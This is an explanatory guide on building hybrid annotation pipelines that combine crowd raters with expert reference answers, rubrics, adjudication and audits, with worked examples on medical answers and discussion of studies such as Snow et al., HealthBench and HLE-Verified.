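# Combining crowd raters with expert rubrics and adjudication: how to build hybrid annotation pipelines and judge their labels

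## What a hybrid pipeline is and which crowd errors need an expert

Annotation means attaching labels to data, such as marking that a scan shows a tumour, that a sentence is sarcastic, or that an answer to a patient's question is correct. Researchers use these labels to train machine-learning models and measure their performance. A hybrid annotation pipeline splits the work between two groups. Crowd raters, who have no specialist training in the subject and work for pay or as volunteers, label most of the items. Experts, whose judgement the project treats as better than the crowd's but who also make mistakes, do the smaller part of the work that needs specialist knowledge.

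Suppose a project has several thousand answers that language models wrote to patients' questions, and each answer must be labeled correct or incorrect. Five crowd raters read each answer and vote, and aggregation turns their votes into one label, either by simple majority or with a statistical model of the raters. The guide for physician raters in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) defines an answer as incorrect if it contains a medical error, covers only part of the solution, omits a necessary specification, or "sounds plausible but is not technically correct". A lay reader can follow all of these instructions and still be unable to tell when an answer meets the last criterion.

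Before the crowd starts, an expert can write a reference answer for raters to compare against, a rubric (a list of criteria, often weighted, with instructions for checking and scoring each one), or gold questions (items with a known expert label, mixed into the work to train and test raters). After the crowd votes but before the labels are final, an item can be sent to an expert, which is called escalation, and the expert's final decision on it is called adjudication. At the end, an expert can review a random sample of finished items, including those on which the crowd agreed, which is called a random audit.

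An hour of expert work has a different effect at each point in the pipeline. A good reference answer makes every later vote on that question more likely to be right. Adjudication corrects one item at a time, and only items that someone has escalated. An audit mostly measures how many wrong labels remain. Which of these is worth the expert's time depends on the kind of mistake the crowd makes.

### Independent and shared error

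If five raters are each right 80% of the time and make mistakes independently, their majority is right 94.2% of the time. This is the combined probability that exactly three (20.5%), four (41.0%) or five (32.8%) of them are right. In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet proved the general result that if voters err independently and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, the majority of a larger (odd-numbered) group is more reliable, and its reliability approaches certainty as the group grows.

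By the same calculation, adding raters makes the majority vote less accurate when each rater is right less than half the time. If each rater is right 40% of the time, a majority of five is right 31.7% of the time, and a majority of eleven is right even less often.

A mixture of the two is harder to spot because average accuracy doesn't reveal it. Suppose each rater is right 90% of the time on four-fifths of the medical answers, but only 40% of the time on the remaining fifth, which contain a plausible mistake. The average accuracy of a single vote is still 80%.

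| Raters per item | Right 80% of the time on every item | Right 40% of the time on every item | Mixture with the same 80% average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 40.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 35.2% | 84.8% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 31.7% | 85.7% |
| 11 | 98.8% | 24.7% | 84.9% |

In the mixture of ordinary and misleading items, accuracy peaks at five raters and then falls back towards 80%, because a very large crowd gets every ordinary item right and every misleading item wrong. Mistakes that most raters make on the same item are shared errors. Extra votes remove independent errors but make shared errors more likely to end up in the final label.

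Keeping raters apart does not prevent this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Jury Theorems* (2021) separates causal independence, where no vote influences another, from statistical independence, which fails whenever voters have something in common, such as evidence, concepts or distracting conditions. Five strangers who each judge a medical answer alone at home have still read the same confident paragraph, and they probably share the same folk beliefs about antibiotics. The entry also explains that people may be right more often than not over a broad class of questions and still be mostly wrong on the particular ones where the evidence misleads, so a crowd's good average accuracy is only weak evidence that its labels on those questions are right.

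### What a statistical model of the raters can and cannot repair

Majority voting gives a careful rater the same weight as one who clicks at random. The standard improvement is a method that Dawid and Skene (1979) developed for medical records in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. It estimates each observer's error rates when nobody knows the patient's true response.

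In their model every rater has a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each true label and a column for each label the rater might give. For medical answers it comes down to two numbers: the rater's sensitivity, here the share of correct answers that the rater accepts, and specificity, the share of incorrect answers that the rater rejects. Given those matrices, the probability that an item's true label *z* is *k* follows from Bayes's rule:

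$$P(z = k \mid y_1, \ldots, y_J) \;\propto\; \pi_k \prod_{j=1}^{J} \theta_j(k, y_j)$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the share of all items whose true label is *k*, $y_j$ is the vote of rater *j*, and $\theta_j(k, y_j)$ is the probability that rater *j* gives that vote to an item whose true label is *k*. The matrices and the true labels are both unknown at the start, so the computation alternates between estimating each. Toloka's open-source implementation, *DawidSkene*, estimates the true labels from the votes and the current matrices, then re-estimates the matrices from those labels. The majority vote is a common starting guess for the true labels.

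The model can overrule a majority, and Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give a worked case from 2014. Transposed to the running example, only 20% of the answers are correct. Rater A accepts 75% of correct answers but also 40% of incorrect ones; for rater B the figures are 65% and 30%, and for rater C 90% and 20%. A and B vote "correct" and C votes "incorrect". The product for "correct" is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975, and for "incorrect" 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768, which leaves an 11% chance that the answer is correct. (A good part of this comes from the low share of correct answers. With equal shares the same three votes would give about 34%.)

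So the model handles careless raters, and also lenient ones, since a consistently lenient rater still provides information. It doesn't handle errors that raters share, because the multiplication in the formula is valid only if raters err independently once the true label is fixed. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) describes this assumption as a simplification of reality, but a very useful one. Suppose five raters each accept 90% of correct answers and 20% of incorrect ones, the batch has equal numbers of both, and all five accept some answer. The formula gives a probability above 99.9% that the answer is correct. But if all five relied on the same fluent phrasing, their votes amount to one piece of evidence, which supports a probability of only 82%. The formula can't distinguish a correct answer from a persuasive incorrect one with the same five votes, because the votes are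 its only input specific to the item.

The estimation step then compounds the problem by treating the false answer as correct, which raises the estimated accuracy of the raters who accepted it and lowers that of the raters who objected. Evaluators of medical tests use the same family of models, with tests in place of raters. *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods* reports that a general pattern of positively correlated errors leads to overestimates of both sensitivity and specificity. Passonneau and Carpenter saw something similar in language data, where raters tended to miss the same hard-to-spot names and so agreed on the wrong answer.

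Some models include a term for correlated mistakes. However, *Latent Class Analysis*, on the diagnosis of schistosomiasis, reports that different versions of these models yield substantially different accuracy estimates, and that with ten tests or fewer the data can hardly distinguish one form of dependence from another. A crowd project with five votes per item is well within that range. The paper proposes using a partial gold standard, which in annotation means expert labels on some of the items.

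### Where a crowd matched experts

*Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (Snow, O'Connor and colleagues, 2008) provides the best-known evidence that a crowd can stand in for experts. The study collected ten labels per item on five language tasks through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks, and compared them with existing expert labels. Raters scored the emotions in news headlines, rated how similar two words are, decided whether one sentence follows from another, put two events in order, and picked the sense of the word "president" in a text.

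On the headlines, it took the mean rating of four crowd raters, on average, to agree with the experts as well as a single expert did. Two raters were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, but surprise took nine, and even ten were not enough for fear. On sentence inference, the majority vote of ten raters was 89.7% accurate, a little below the 91% and 96% agreement that earlier studies had reported among experts. When labeling the meaning of the word "president", the crowd differed from the expert label in one of 177 cases, by nine votes to one. The crowd was right, because the expert label had marked the Egyptian president as the head of a company.

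The result is sound, but it depends on the choice of tasks. Snow and colleagues picked tasks they expected non-experts to find natural and learnable. Any fluent reader already knows enough to tell which of two events came first, so the mistakes are mostly lapses and personal quirks, which averaging removes. For word meanings, Passonneau and Carpenter add that the truth about what a word means derives from agreement among the people who use the language, so a crowd of speakers is close to being the authority. Agreement among patients, however, can't establish whether a drug is safe in pregnancy.

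Crowd raters who lack medical knowledge often accept inaccurate medical answers. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), four physicians graded 150 answers by GPT-3, an early language model, and online participants then judged whether a selection of them was valid. Participants called 95% of the high-accuracy answers valid, and 87% of the low-accuracy ones. They rejected the other 13% of low-accuracy answers, which can be read as a specificity of 13%. If the votes were independent and the low-accuracy answers all equally deceptive, a majority of five participants would reject just under 2% of those answers.

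That last figure applies only roughly to crowd raters. The study's "low accuracy" answers included some that physicians had mostly graded "maybe", its participants were imagining themselves as patients and had no rubric or training, and GPT-3 is long out of date. Newer models make fewer errors, but there is little reason to expect laypeople to spot the remaining ones more easily. It still seems safe to conclude that a crowd without help accepts too many bad answers.

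Experts are not the right judges of everything about a medical answer. Lay readers are arguably a better source on whether a patient can understand it. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated the same set of answers. Only the physicians scored medical accuracy and potential harm. The laypeople scored ease of understanding, trustworthiness and whether they could act on the advice.

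Snow and colleagues also in effect built an early hybrid. They used a small number of expert labels to estimate each rater's confusion matrix directly and weighted the votes accordingly. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.0 percentage points over plain voting on sentence inference and 3.4 on event order. The crowd already had the knowledge these tasks required, so the expert labels were used only to identify the reliable raters.

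### A pilot to find out whether a hybrid is needed

A project can usually find out which situation it is in before it commits a budget. It can draw a random sample of items, have the crowd label them exactly as it would in production, and have experts label the same items without seeing the crowd's votes. The experts also should not know who or what wrote each answer. In the study by Shekar and colleagues, physicians who knew the source rated AI answers significantly lower than doctors' answers, while among a separate group who did not know it, the ratings did not differ significantly.

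Here is an invented result for 200 medical answers, with five crowd votes on each.

| | Expert: correct | Expert: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd majority: correct | 133 | 36 |
| Crowd majority: incorrect | 7 | 24 |

Overall agreement is 78.5%, only 8.5 points higher than accepting every answer unread would score. The columns are more useful because they show that the crowd's sensitivity is 95% (133 of 140) and its specificity is 40% (24 of 60). Of the 169 answers the crowd labeled "correct", the experts judged 36 incorrect, or about one in five. With only 60 incorrect answers in the sample, the specificity estimate has a margin of error of about twelve points either way, so a project that cares about rare errors needs a larger pilot or an extra batch of suspect answers, reported separately.

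The next step is to compare the majority with single votes. If individual raters reject 43% of the incorrect answers and the majority rejects 40%, five votes do no better than one. This suggests that the raters share the same errors, and the project should spend its money on experts rather than more raters. If single votes instead rejected 70% and the majority 84%, most of the errors would be independent, and more votes or a Dawid–Skene model might be enough. The vote counts on the 36 wrongly accepted answers show where expert help is needed. Narrow splits can go to an adjudicator, but an answer that all five raters accepted will never be flagged as a dispute, so the raters need expert help earlier, through a reference answer or a rubric.

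The expert column contains errors as well. If the experts wrongly rejected 5% of some 140 sound answers, about seven good answers would be in the "incorrect" column, and the crowd would be marked wrong for accepting them. *Using a Web-Based Application to Define the Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests* notes that ignoring errors in the gold standard can make a new medical test look worse than it is. Sending only the 43 disagreements to a second expert is known as discrepancy analysis, and *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* advises against it because it gives biased estimates. The second expert can turn some disagreements into agreements but never sees the items on which crowd and expert made the same mistake, so the crowd's measured accuracy can rise but not fall.

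It is better to have two experts independently label the whole sample, or at least a random part drawn from all four cells. If the experts disagree with each other about as often as with the crowd, the project should settle its definition of "correct" before hiring anyone.

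## Writing reference answers for a crowd to check against

A reference answer defines "correct" for a particular question. It lets a rater judge an answer about a drug mostly by deciding whether two pieces of text mean the same thing, rather than by knowing some pharmacology. That is close to the sentence-inference task in Snow and colleagues' study, on which the crowd came near the experts. If ten models answer a question and five raters read each answer, a single reference written by an expert guides fifty votes, so a mistake in it misguides all fifty.

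### From a reference to a score

Suppose a patient asks whether it is safe to drink grapefruit juice while taking simvastatin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. The expert starts by writing the answer in full:

> No, avoid grapefruit juice while you take simvastatin. Grapefruit blocks an enzyme that breaks down the drug, so more of the drug reaches your blood, and that can damage your muscles. Having the juice and the tablet at different times of day does not help, because the effect lasts a day or more. Contact a doctor promptly if you have unexplained muscle pain or dark urine.

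The expert then lists acceptable variants. "Builds up in your body" counts as "more of it reaches your blood", and an answer can leave out the enzyme. The expert separately lists disqualifying errors, which make an answer unsafe even if the rest is correct. In this example, the error is suggesting that taking the juice and the tablet at different times solves the problem. Few lay raters would object to that suggestion without the list, since it is sensible advice for some other drugs.

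Finally, the expert splits the reference into single facts, and raters mark each one as present, absent or contradicted in the answer they are judging. Suppose a model wrote: "It's best to skip grapefruit juice, because it makes the drug build up in your body. If you really want a glass, have it in the morning and take your tablet at night. Tell your doctor if your muscles ache for no reason." Five raters might vote as follows (the votes are invented).

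| Fact from the reference | Present | Absent | Contradicted | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid grapefruit juice with simvastatin | 4 | 0 | 1 | Present |
| Grapefruit raises the amount of drug in the blood | 5 | 0 | 0 | Present |
| The extra drug can damage muscles | 1 | 4 | 0 | Absent |
| Separating juice and tablet does not help | 0 | 1 | 4 | Contradicted |
| Unexplained muscle pain needs a doctor | 5 | 0 | 0 | Present |
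| Dark urine needs a doctor | 0 | 5 | 0 | Absent |

The answer contains three of the six facts and scores 50%, but the fact it contradicts is on the disqualifying list, so the label is "incorrect" whatever the score. (The rubric should specify whether all facts count equally.) The last sentence of the reference had to be split into two facts, one about muscle pain and one about dark urine. If they had shared a row, the answer would have been half right, and each rater would have had to decide alone how to score that row.

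This score covers only what is in the reference. If the model had added that grapefruit has no effect on atorvastatin, a related drug, it would have been wrong, and none of the six rows would have covered the error. The form therefore needs a box where raters copy any claim that the reference doesn't cover, and an expert has to check those claims.

### What splitting does for agreement

Scoring a text fact by fact comes from research on automatic summarisation, where the reference is a summary written by a person. In the Pyramid method, which Nenkova and Passonneau introduced in 2004, experts extract every fact from several reference summaries of the same material, merge the duplicates, and weight each fact by the number of references that contain it. Annotators then check a machine's summary for each fact. *Automated text summarisation and evidence-based medicine* (2017) describes the score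 as the sum of the weights found, divided by the sum for the best possible summary within the length limit. For example, with four references, a summary containing facts of weight 4, 3 and 1 has a sum of 8, so if the best possible sum is 11, it scores 8/11, or 0.73.

The Pyramid method is laborious, and few projects used it. Shapira, Gabay and colleagues (2019), in *Crowdsourcing Lightweight Pyramids for Manual Summary Evaluation*, had crowd raters both extract the statements and check them. Two raters per reference each copied out eight short statements. The researchers sampled 32 of the roughly 51 statements per topic, and five raters decided whether each one followed from the machine's summary. On the 2006 test data, the system scores from this process correlated at 0.74 with the experts' Pyramid scores, compared with 0.60 for scores from experts who had rated each summary as a whole.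 On the 2005 data, both reached 0.81. The comparison somewhat favours the crowd, because the experts' Pyramid scores were also based on checking individual facts. Scores from the crowdsourced version were also more stable, changing by 10% on average in a repeat run, compared with 24% for crowd ratings of whole summaries.

So a crowd can both split a reference into statements and check answers against it, at least when the text is ordinary prose. Cutting the raters from five to three per statement lowered the correlation by 6 to 8 points, and on some topics the 32 sampled statements missed important information. For medical answers, I expect missing information to matter more, since the omitted statement might be the warning about spacing.

 

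For *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (Liu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2022), the researchers wrote all the facts themselves, about 21,800 from 2,500 reference summaries, and crowd raters who had passed a qualification test matched them to the systems' summaries. In-house annotation took more than 150 hours, or roughly four minutes per reference if all of that time went into writing facts. Each reference was used to judge 8 to 12 systems. On a subset of 100 articles, raters from the same pool also scored whole summaries from 1 to 5. Agreement differed widely between the two tasks, as measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance.

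| What the raters judged | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|
| Each fact from the reference, present or not | 0.76 |
| The whole summary against the reference | 0.27 |
| The whole summary against the source article | 0.22 |
| The whole summary with nothing to compare it to | 0.35 |

Raters who had the reference but no list of facts agreed about as poorly as those who had only the article. Most of the gain in agreement therefore seems to come from splitting the reference into facts, although the samples and scales differ too much to measure the gain precisely. *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* (2020) used a similar design, with about 10.5 facts per reference and four raters per summary at 15 to 20 cents each. Liu and colleagues put its agreement at 0.66.

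The scores that raters gave with the article in front of them also had a correlation of 0.93, across systems, with the scores they gave without it, and 0.88 with the length of the summary. In other words, they largely rewarded long summaries that they would have liked anyway, which is a shared error. To keep length from inflating the fact score as well, the study defines a second version with a penalty:

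$$\tilde{f} = e^{\min\left(0,\ \frac{1 - |s|/|r|}{\alpha}\right)} \times \frac{\text{facts found}}{\text{facts in the reference}}$$

Here $|s|$ and $|r|$ are the lengths of the summary and the reference in words, and $\alpha$ (unrelated to Krippendorff's) sets the strength of the penalty. With $\alpha = 2$, a summary 40% longer than its reference loses 18% of its score. The penalty is the same for true and false additions, so it can't replace the box of extra claims.

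High agreement among raters still doesn't show that they are right. Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022), in *A Needle in a Haystack*, put 200 Mechanical Turk workers through a qualification test and an hour-long endurance task, and 12 passed both. Eight of them then scored how far whole summaries and a reference covered the same information, with an alpha of 0.53, against 0.08 for unselected workers. But on 50 randomly chosen questions, their correlation with expert judgements was 0.03, with a 95% interval from −0.61 to 0.65, which is too wide to show whether the selected raters were right. A project that selects raters for agreement also needs to test them against expert labels.

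### When the reference is wrong

Experts get hard questions wrong more often than one might expect. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,500 questions from subject experts to test language models. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse checked the chemistry and biology questions against published literature and found about 29% of the answers incorrect or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The article adds that the original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy in full.

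Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, reviewed the whole exam, passing 668 questions unchanged, repairing 1,143 and leaving 689 as uncertain. They passed only questions about which they had no serious doubt, and a question could also fail for being ambiguous, so the 73% that didn't pass unchanged did not necessarily all have wrong answers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark that expert mathematicians had written and vetted. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338.

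These rates probably overstate the danger for a project with ordinary patient questions. The questions are close to the limit of what specialists can answer, and an exam meant to defeat models may collect faulty items, since a wrong answer key defeats every model. But even a modest error rate uses up much of what a reference is worth. If a share *r* of the references is right, and the crowd's majority compares correctly with probability *m*, the accuracy of the labels is

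$$A = r\,m + (1 - r)(1 - m)$$

provided that a wrong reference always reverses the right label. Take *m* = 95%. With perfect references the labels are 95% accurate. With 95% of the references right, accuracy is 90.5%, and with 90% right it is 86%, which is hardly better than the 85.7% that five unaided raters reached in the mixture of ordinary and misleading items described earlier. At FutureHouse's rate of 29% wrong, it would be 69%. Splitting softens this, because one wrong fact out of six need not reverse the whole label.

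A second expert can catch errors in a reference answer, and this works better if they answer the question before seeing the first answer. Both benchmarks suggest that a quick review of a finished answer misses many errors. Suppose each expert is wrong on 10% of questions, independently of the other. They will disagree on at least 18% of questions, which someone then has to settle, and agree on a wrong answer on at most 1%. Experts who learned from the same textbook share some errors, so the real figure could be higher than 1%. A project that can't afford two answers to every question can still pay for a second answer on a random sample to estimate its error rate.

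Zhai and colleagues used a similar arrangement for their repairs. Two expert teams proposed corrections independently, and internal experts chose or combined them. Questions that remained doubtful went into the uncertain set, with a note of the specialist knowledge each one needs. A pipeline should also allow for questions with no settled reference answer and keep them away from the crowd. The study did not compare two teams with one, so we don't know how much the second team improved the answers.

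Raters can also help catch bad references if the form has a "reference looks wrong" button. The nearest public example is the bounty that Scale AI, one of the exam's makers, offered for reports of significant errors in its questions and answers. A lay rater can notice that a reference contradicts itself or answers a different question, but will rarely notice a wrong dose, so the button can't replace the second expert. Comparing models' answers may reveal more errors. If most models contradict the reference on the same fact, an expert should check the reference before anyone marks the models wrong. Zhai and colleagues report a strong association between models' confidence and errors in the question or its answer, and the models' accuracy on the faulty questions rose by 30 to 40 points after repair. Some of that gain may be circular, because the team had used model solutions to help decide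 which questions were faulty.

### When a correct answer differs from the reference

Raters may also mark down a correct answer because it doesn't resemble the reference (anchoring, or reference bias). Fomicheva and Specia (2016) tested this in *Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation*, using 100 machine translations from Chinese. Four groups of five translators or language researchers rated the same translations on a five-point scale, and each group compared them with a different professional translation. The group averages ranged from 1.98 to 2.74. The machine translation "But all this is beyond the control of you" scored 3.4 when the reference was "But all this is beyond your control", and 2.0 when it was "However, you cannot choose yourself".

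The study concluded that references strongly bias raters, but *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Ma, Graham and colleagues, 2017) found errors in the study's statistics. The confidence intervals were too narrow, and after correction, raters with the same reference no longer agreed significantly more than raters with different ones. The group averages differed by 0.76, but individual raters who had the same reference differed by up to 0.97, so the gap between groups could come from some raters being stricter than others.

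Ma and colleagues then ran their own test with crowd raters, on the same 100 translations and 70 more from English to Spanish. The raters judged each translation once against an ordinary reference and once against a copy of the machine's output in which a translator had changed only what they saw as mistakes. If anchoring is strong, good translations with unusual wording should score well against the corrected copy and badly against the ordinary reference, but very few did. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.89 for Chinese and 0.85 for Spanish. One of the two clear exceptions came from a mistake in the reference. In the other, the machine translation and the reference used different legitimate meanings of "a straightforward man".

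This is the better experiment, and it suggests that quality-controlled crowds can disregard differences in wording. It can't rule out that a reference makes raters stricter on all answers, because the study standardised the scores, which would remove a uniform drop. Such a drop would matter for a pipeline that labels answers correct or incorrect.

The "straightforward man" case is closer to what goes wrong with medical answers. Two treatments can both be right, and a rater whose reference mentions only one can't judge the other. Fomicheva and Specia recommend that raters compare a translation with its source instead of a reference, but that requires bilingual raters, and the medical equivalent would be a crowd of doctors. It is more practical to write several references, or at least to list the valid alternatives among the acceptable variants. Neither translation study gave a rater more than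 one reference at a time, so neither measured how much this would help.

A project with several references also has to decide how to combine them. For treatments, an answer should match one reference completely, because mixing advice from different references could be dangerous. The Pyramid method instead pools the facts from all the references and gives little weight to a fact that only one expert mentioned. This limits the influence of one expert's habits, but it also gives little weight to a warning that only one expert knew about.

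## Writing rubrics and training the crowd to apply them

A reference answer works well when a correct answer has to match a known set of facts. Doctors also judge answers on qualities that are hard to capture in a reference, such as whether a worried parent would know when to call for help. A rubric breaks those judgements into criteria that a crowd rater can check one at a time, and a good criterion can be reused across hundreds of questions, whereas each question needs its own reference answer. Rubrics save expert time only if raters read each criterion the way its author meant it, so the expert has to both write the criteria and teach the crowd to use them.

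### From "clinically appropriate" to something a rater can check

Suppose a parent writes that their two-year-old has had diarrhoea and vomiting since yesterday, and asks what to do. A project could ask raters whether "the advice is clinically appropriate". A doctor can answer that because they know which specific things to look for. A crowd rater doesn't, and will probably go by whether the answer sounds caring and competent.

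One way to get the list of criteria from an expert is to show them a dozen real answers, good and bad, and have them explain each verdict. A comment like "It never says when to worry" then becomes a criterion about warning signs. Each criterion, like each fact from a reference, should cover one thing that the rater can see is in the answer or missing from it. A number or a list should replace words like "adequate". The expert also has to decide in advance anything that requires medical knowledge. For example, "Recommends urgent care if the symptoms are serious" is a poor criterion because the rater can't judge which symptoms are serious.

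Yes-or-no questions are usually the safest format. In the summary-rating study by Liu, Fabbri and colleagues, crowd raters agreed far more on whether single facts were present than on a score from 1 to 5. Raters still need examples of the boundary between yes and no, ideally one that barely passes and one that barely fails. Here is a possible rubric for the parent's question (the points are invented).

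| Does the answer... | Points | Counts as yes | Counts as no |
|---|---|---|---|
| tell the parent to give small, frequent drinks? | +5 | "A few sips every five minutes" | "Keep her hydrated" |
| mention oral rehydration solution? | +3 | "Rehydration sachets from a pharmacy" | "A sports drink" |
| name at least two signs of dehydration from the list? | +5 | "No tears, and hardly any wet nappies" | "Watch out for dehydration" |
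| say to get medical help the same day if such a sign appears? | +8 | "Call a doctor today if you see this" | "See a doctor if you are worried" |
| say to get medical help for blood in the stool? | +4 | "Blood in her nappy needs a doctor" | "Look for anything unusual" |
| recommend a medicine to stop the diarrhoea? | −10 | "A little loperamide should settle it" | "Don't give her loperamide" |

The rubric comes with a list of dehydration signs: few wet nappies, no tears when crying, a dry mouth, sunken eyes and unusual sleepiness. The last row needs its examples most, because a hurried rater who sees the word "loperamide" may tick yes for an answer that warns against it.

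If the raters' majority decides each row, the score is the points the answer earned divided by the most it could have earned, with a floor of zero:

$$\text{score} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_{w_i > 0} w_i}\right)$$

Here $w_i$ is the number of points for criterion *i*, and $m_i$ is 1 if the majority ticked yes and 0 otherwise. An example answer recommends small sips and rehydration solution, tells the parent to call a doctor the same day if the child cries without tears, says nothing about blood, and suggests loperamide. It earns 5 + 3 + 8 = 16 points and loses 10, for a score of 6 out of 25, or 24%. Without the loperamide it would score 64%. If the rubric lacked a boundary example and the raters let a single sign of dehydration count as two, the score would rise from 24% to 44%.

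Weighted scoring can penalize dangerous advice too little. An answer that meets all five positive criteria but also recommends loperamide still scores 15 out of 25, or 60%. If the project wants a label of correct or incorrect, it is safer to treat recommending loperamide as a disqualifying error, like those listed in a reference answer. The other weights reflect the expert's opinion about what matters most, and raters don't need to see them. The project can recompute its results with equal weights, and if the ranking of the models changes, it should tell readers that the ranking depends on the expert's opinion.

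### HealthBench, where a model applies the rubric

The best-known set of physician-written rubrics is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025 to test language models on health questions. Its 262 physicians wrote 48,562 distinct criteria for 5,000 conversations, or roughly ten per conversation (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025). Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, and an answer's score is the points it earns divided by the maximum available. The rater, however, is a language model, GPT-4.1, which decides whether the answer meets each criterion.

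To check the model, OpenAI also asked physicians to make the same decisions on part of the material. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) reanalysed these 60,896 decisions, which 186 physicians made on 29,511 cases. Each case pairs one answer with one criterion. The physicians disagreed with each other on 22.5% of the cases. GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. Its macro F1 score, which averages how well it identified "met" and "not met", was 0.709, where 1 is perfect.

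No lay raters took part in the check, so it doesn't show whether a crowd with these rubrics would also do about as well as a physician. When a criterion requires an answer to seek the relevant context, a physician already knows which context is relevant, and GPT-4.1 was also trained on a great deal of medical text. The check also covers only the 34 criteria that OpenAI calls consensus criteria, not the tens of thousands that physicians wrote for single conversations.

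The physicians' disagreements are still useful to anyone writing criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models classify the criteria as factual, procedural or normative (calling for a value judgement). Physicians disagreed more on criteria with more normative language, but this and two measures of length together explained only about 1% of the variation in disagreement. The criterion a case belonged to explained 3.6% to 6.9%, depending on the measure. Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that making rubrics more specific helps only slightly.

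That conclusion is probably too pessimistic. Percentages of variance are misleading for an outcome that is either "split" or "not split", because most of the variation is chance that no criterion could explain. On the measure that gives 3.9%, the criteria's disagreement rates have a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points around an average of 23%, so one criterion might split physicians on 15% of answers and another on 31%. Some of that gap comes from the subject rather than the wording, but removing even part of it would be worth an afternoon of rewriting before several thousand items go to a crowd.

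Missing information made a bigger difference. When a conversation lacked context or used ambiguous phrasing, the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high as in conversations without uncertainty. For example, if physicians disagreed on 20% of clear conversations, they would disagree on 39% of these. Disagreement did not rise when the medical knowledge itself was uncertain. A rubric should therefore tell raters what to assume when the patient hasn't mentioned their age, dose or other medicines.

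### Two tests of people who did not write the rubric

In *Almost an Expert*, Yuan, Luther and colleagues (2016) tested whether a rubric can make up for missing expertise. Fifteen students on a design course each submitted a draft of a weather dashboard. The researchers hired 36 online workers to critique the drafts, 12 of them experts with a design degree and professional experience. They randomly assigned the workers to critique with or without a rubric, which listed design principles from the course's instructors. Workers with the rubric picked a principle, with the option to read its description, then marked the part of the design it applied to and added a comment. Workers without it had only the marking tool and an empty comment box. The students then rated the helpfulness of each critique from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it or whether that person had used the rubric.

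Without the rubric, the students found the experts' critiques more helpful than the novices'. With it, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The rubric made critiques more specific and more positive in tone, and both qualities were associated with higher ratings. The experts' highly rated critiques still gave clear reasons more often, while the novices' reasons tended to be shallow.

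This is encouraging for rubrics, but it is weak evidence about accuracy because nobody checked whether the critiques were right. The principles closely matched the ones the instructors used for grading, so students had good reason to like comments that mentioned them, whoever wrote them. Nearly all the experts came from a different website from the novices and earned $3.75 per design, against $0.75 on the novices' site, so the comparison can't separate the effect of expertise from that of pay. And with 36 workers, the lack of a significant difference doesn't mean the two groups were equal. The study does support the claim that a rubric can point novices to what an expert would look at. That may be most of what an annotation project needs, since a label doesn't have to come with a good explanation. However, Krause, Garncarz and colleagues caution in *Critique style guide* that a rubric written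 for one area of design may not suit another.

More recently, *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues, 2026) directly examined whether an outsider reads criteria as their author does. The experts were 27 people who knew certain objects from their own lives, either as blind or low-vision people in the UK or as residents of the Indian states of Kerala and Tamil Nadu. In hour-long workshops, they explained what was right or wrong with images of objects such as a guide cane or a Kasavu saree. The researchers turned these explanations into a rubric for each of six objects, with five to ten core features written as yes-or-no criteria. They left out points participants clearly disagreed on, such as whether a cane may have red tape on it. An image counted as "appropriate" only if it met every criterion.

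The researcher who had led the workshops and written the rubric then labeled 50 new AI-generated images of each object. A coauthor who had not worked with the participants labeled the same images with the same rubric. The last column below, calculated from the study's figures, shows how often the coauthor would have agreed with the researcher by rejecting every image without looking.

| Object | Appropriate, according to the rubric's author | Agreement with the second annotator | Agreement from rejecting everything |
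|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 64% | 60% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 88% | 92% |
| Pallanguzhi (board game) | 18% | 92% | 82% |
| Mridangam (drum) | 10% | 94% | 90% |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 94% | 88% |
| Chundan Vallam (racing boat) | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Agreement of 64% to 100% is less impressive when one compares the last two columns. The second annotator did barely better on the cane than someone who never looked at the images, and slightly worse on the braille notetaker. We can learn little from the perfect agreement on the boat, because no model had produced an acceptable image of it.

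When the annotators compared notes, much of the disagreement came from the wording. One criterion required that the cane "must have sections that are a white color", and an annotator took the plural to mean at least two. Changing it to "at least one section" would solve that. The ban on "heavy embellishment" of the saree was harder, with 58% agreement. The workshop participants accepted a woven pattern in the golden border but objected to extra decoration on the rest of the cloth. The rubric's author remembered this, but it wasn't in the criterion, and the second annotator rejected any embellishment. Writing "no pattern outside the border" would have made the distinction explicit.

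When an image must meet every criterion, even a low error rate on each one leads raters to reject many good images. The cane's rubric has seven criteria, so a rater who judges each correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, would accept a flawless image only 70% of the time.

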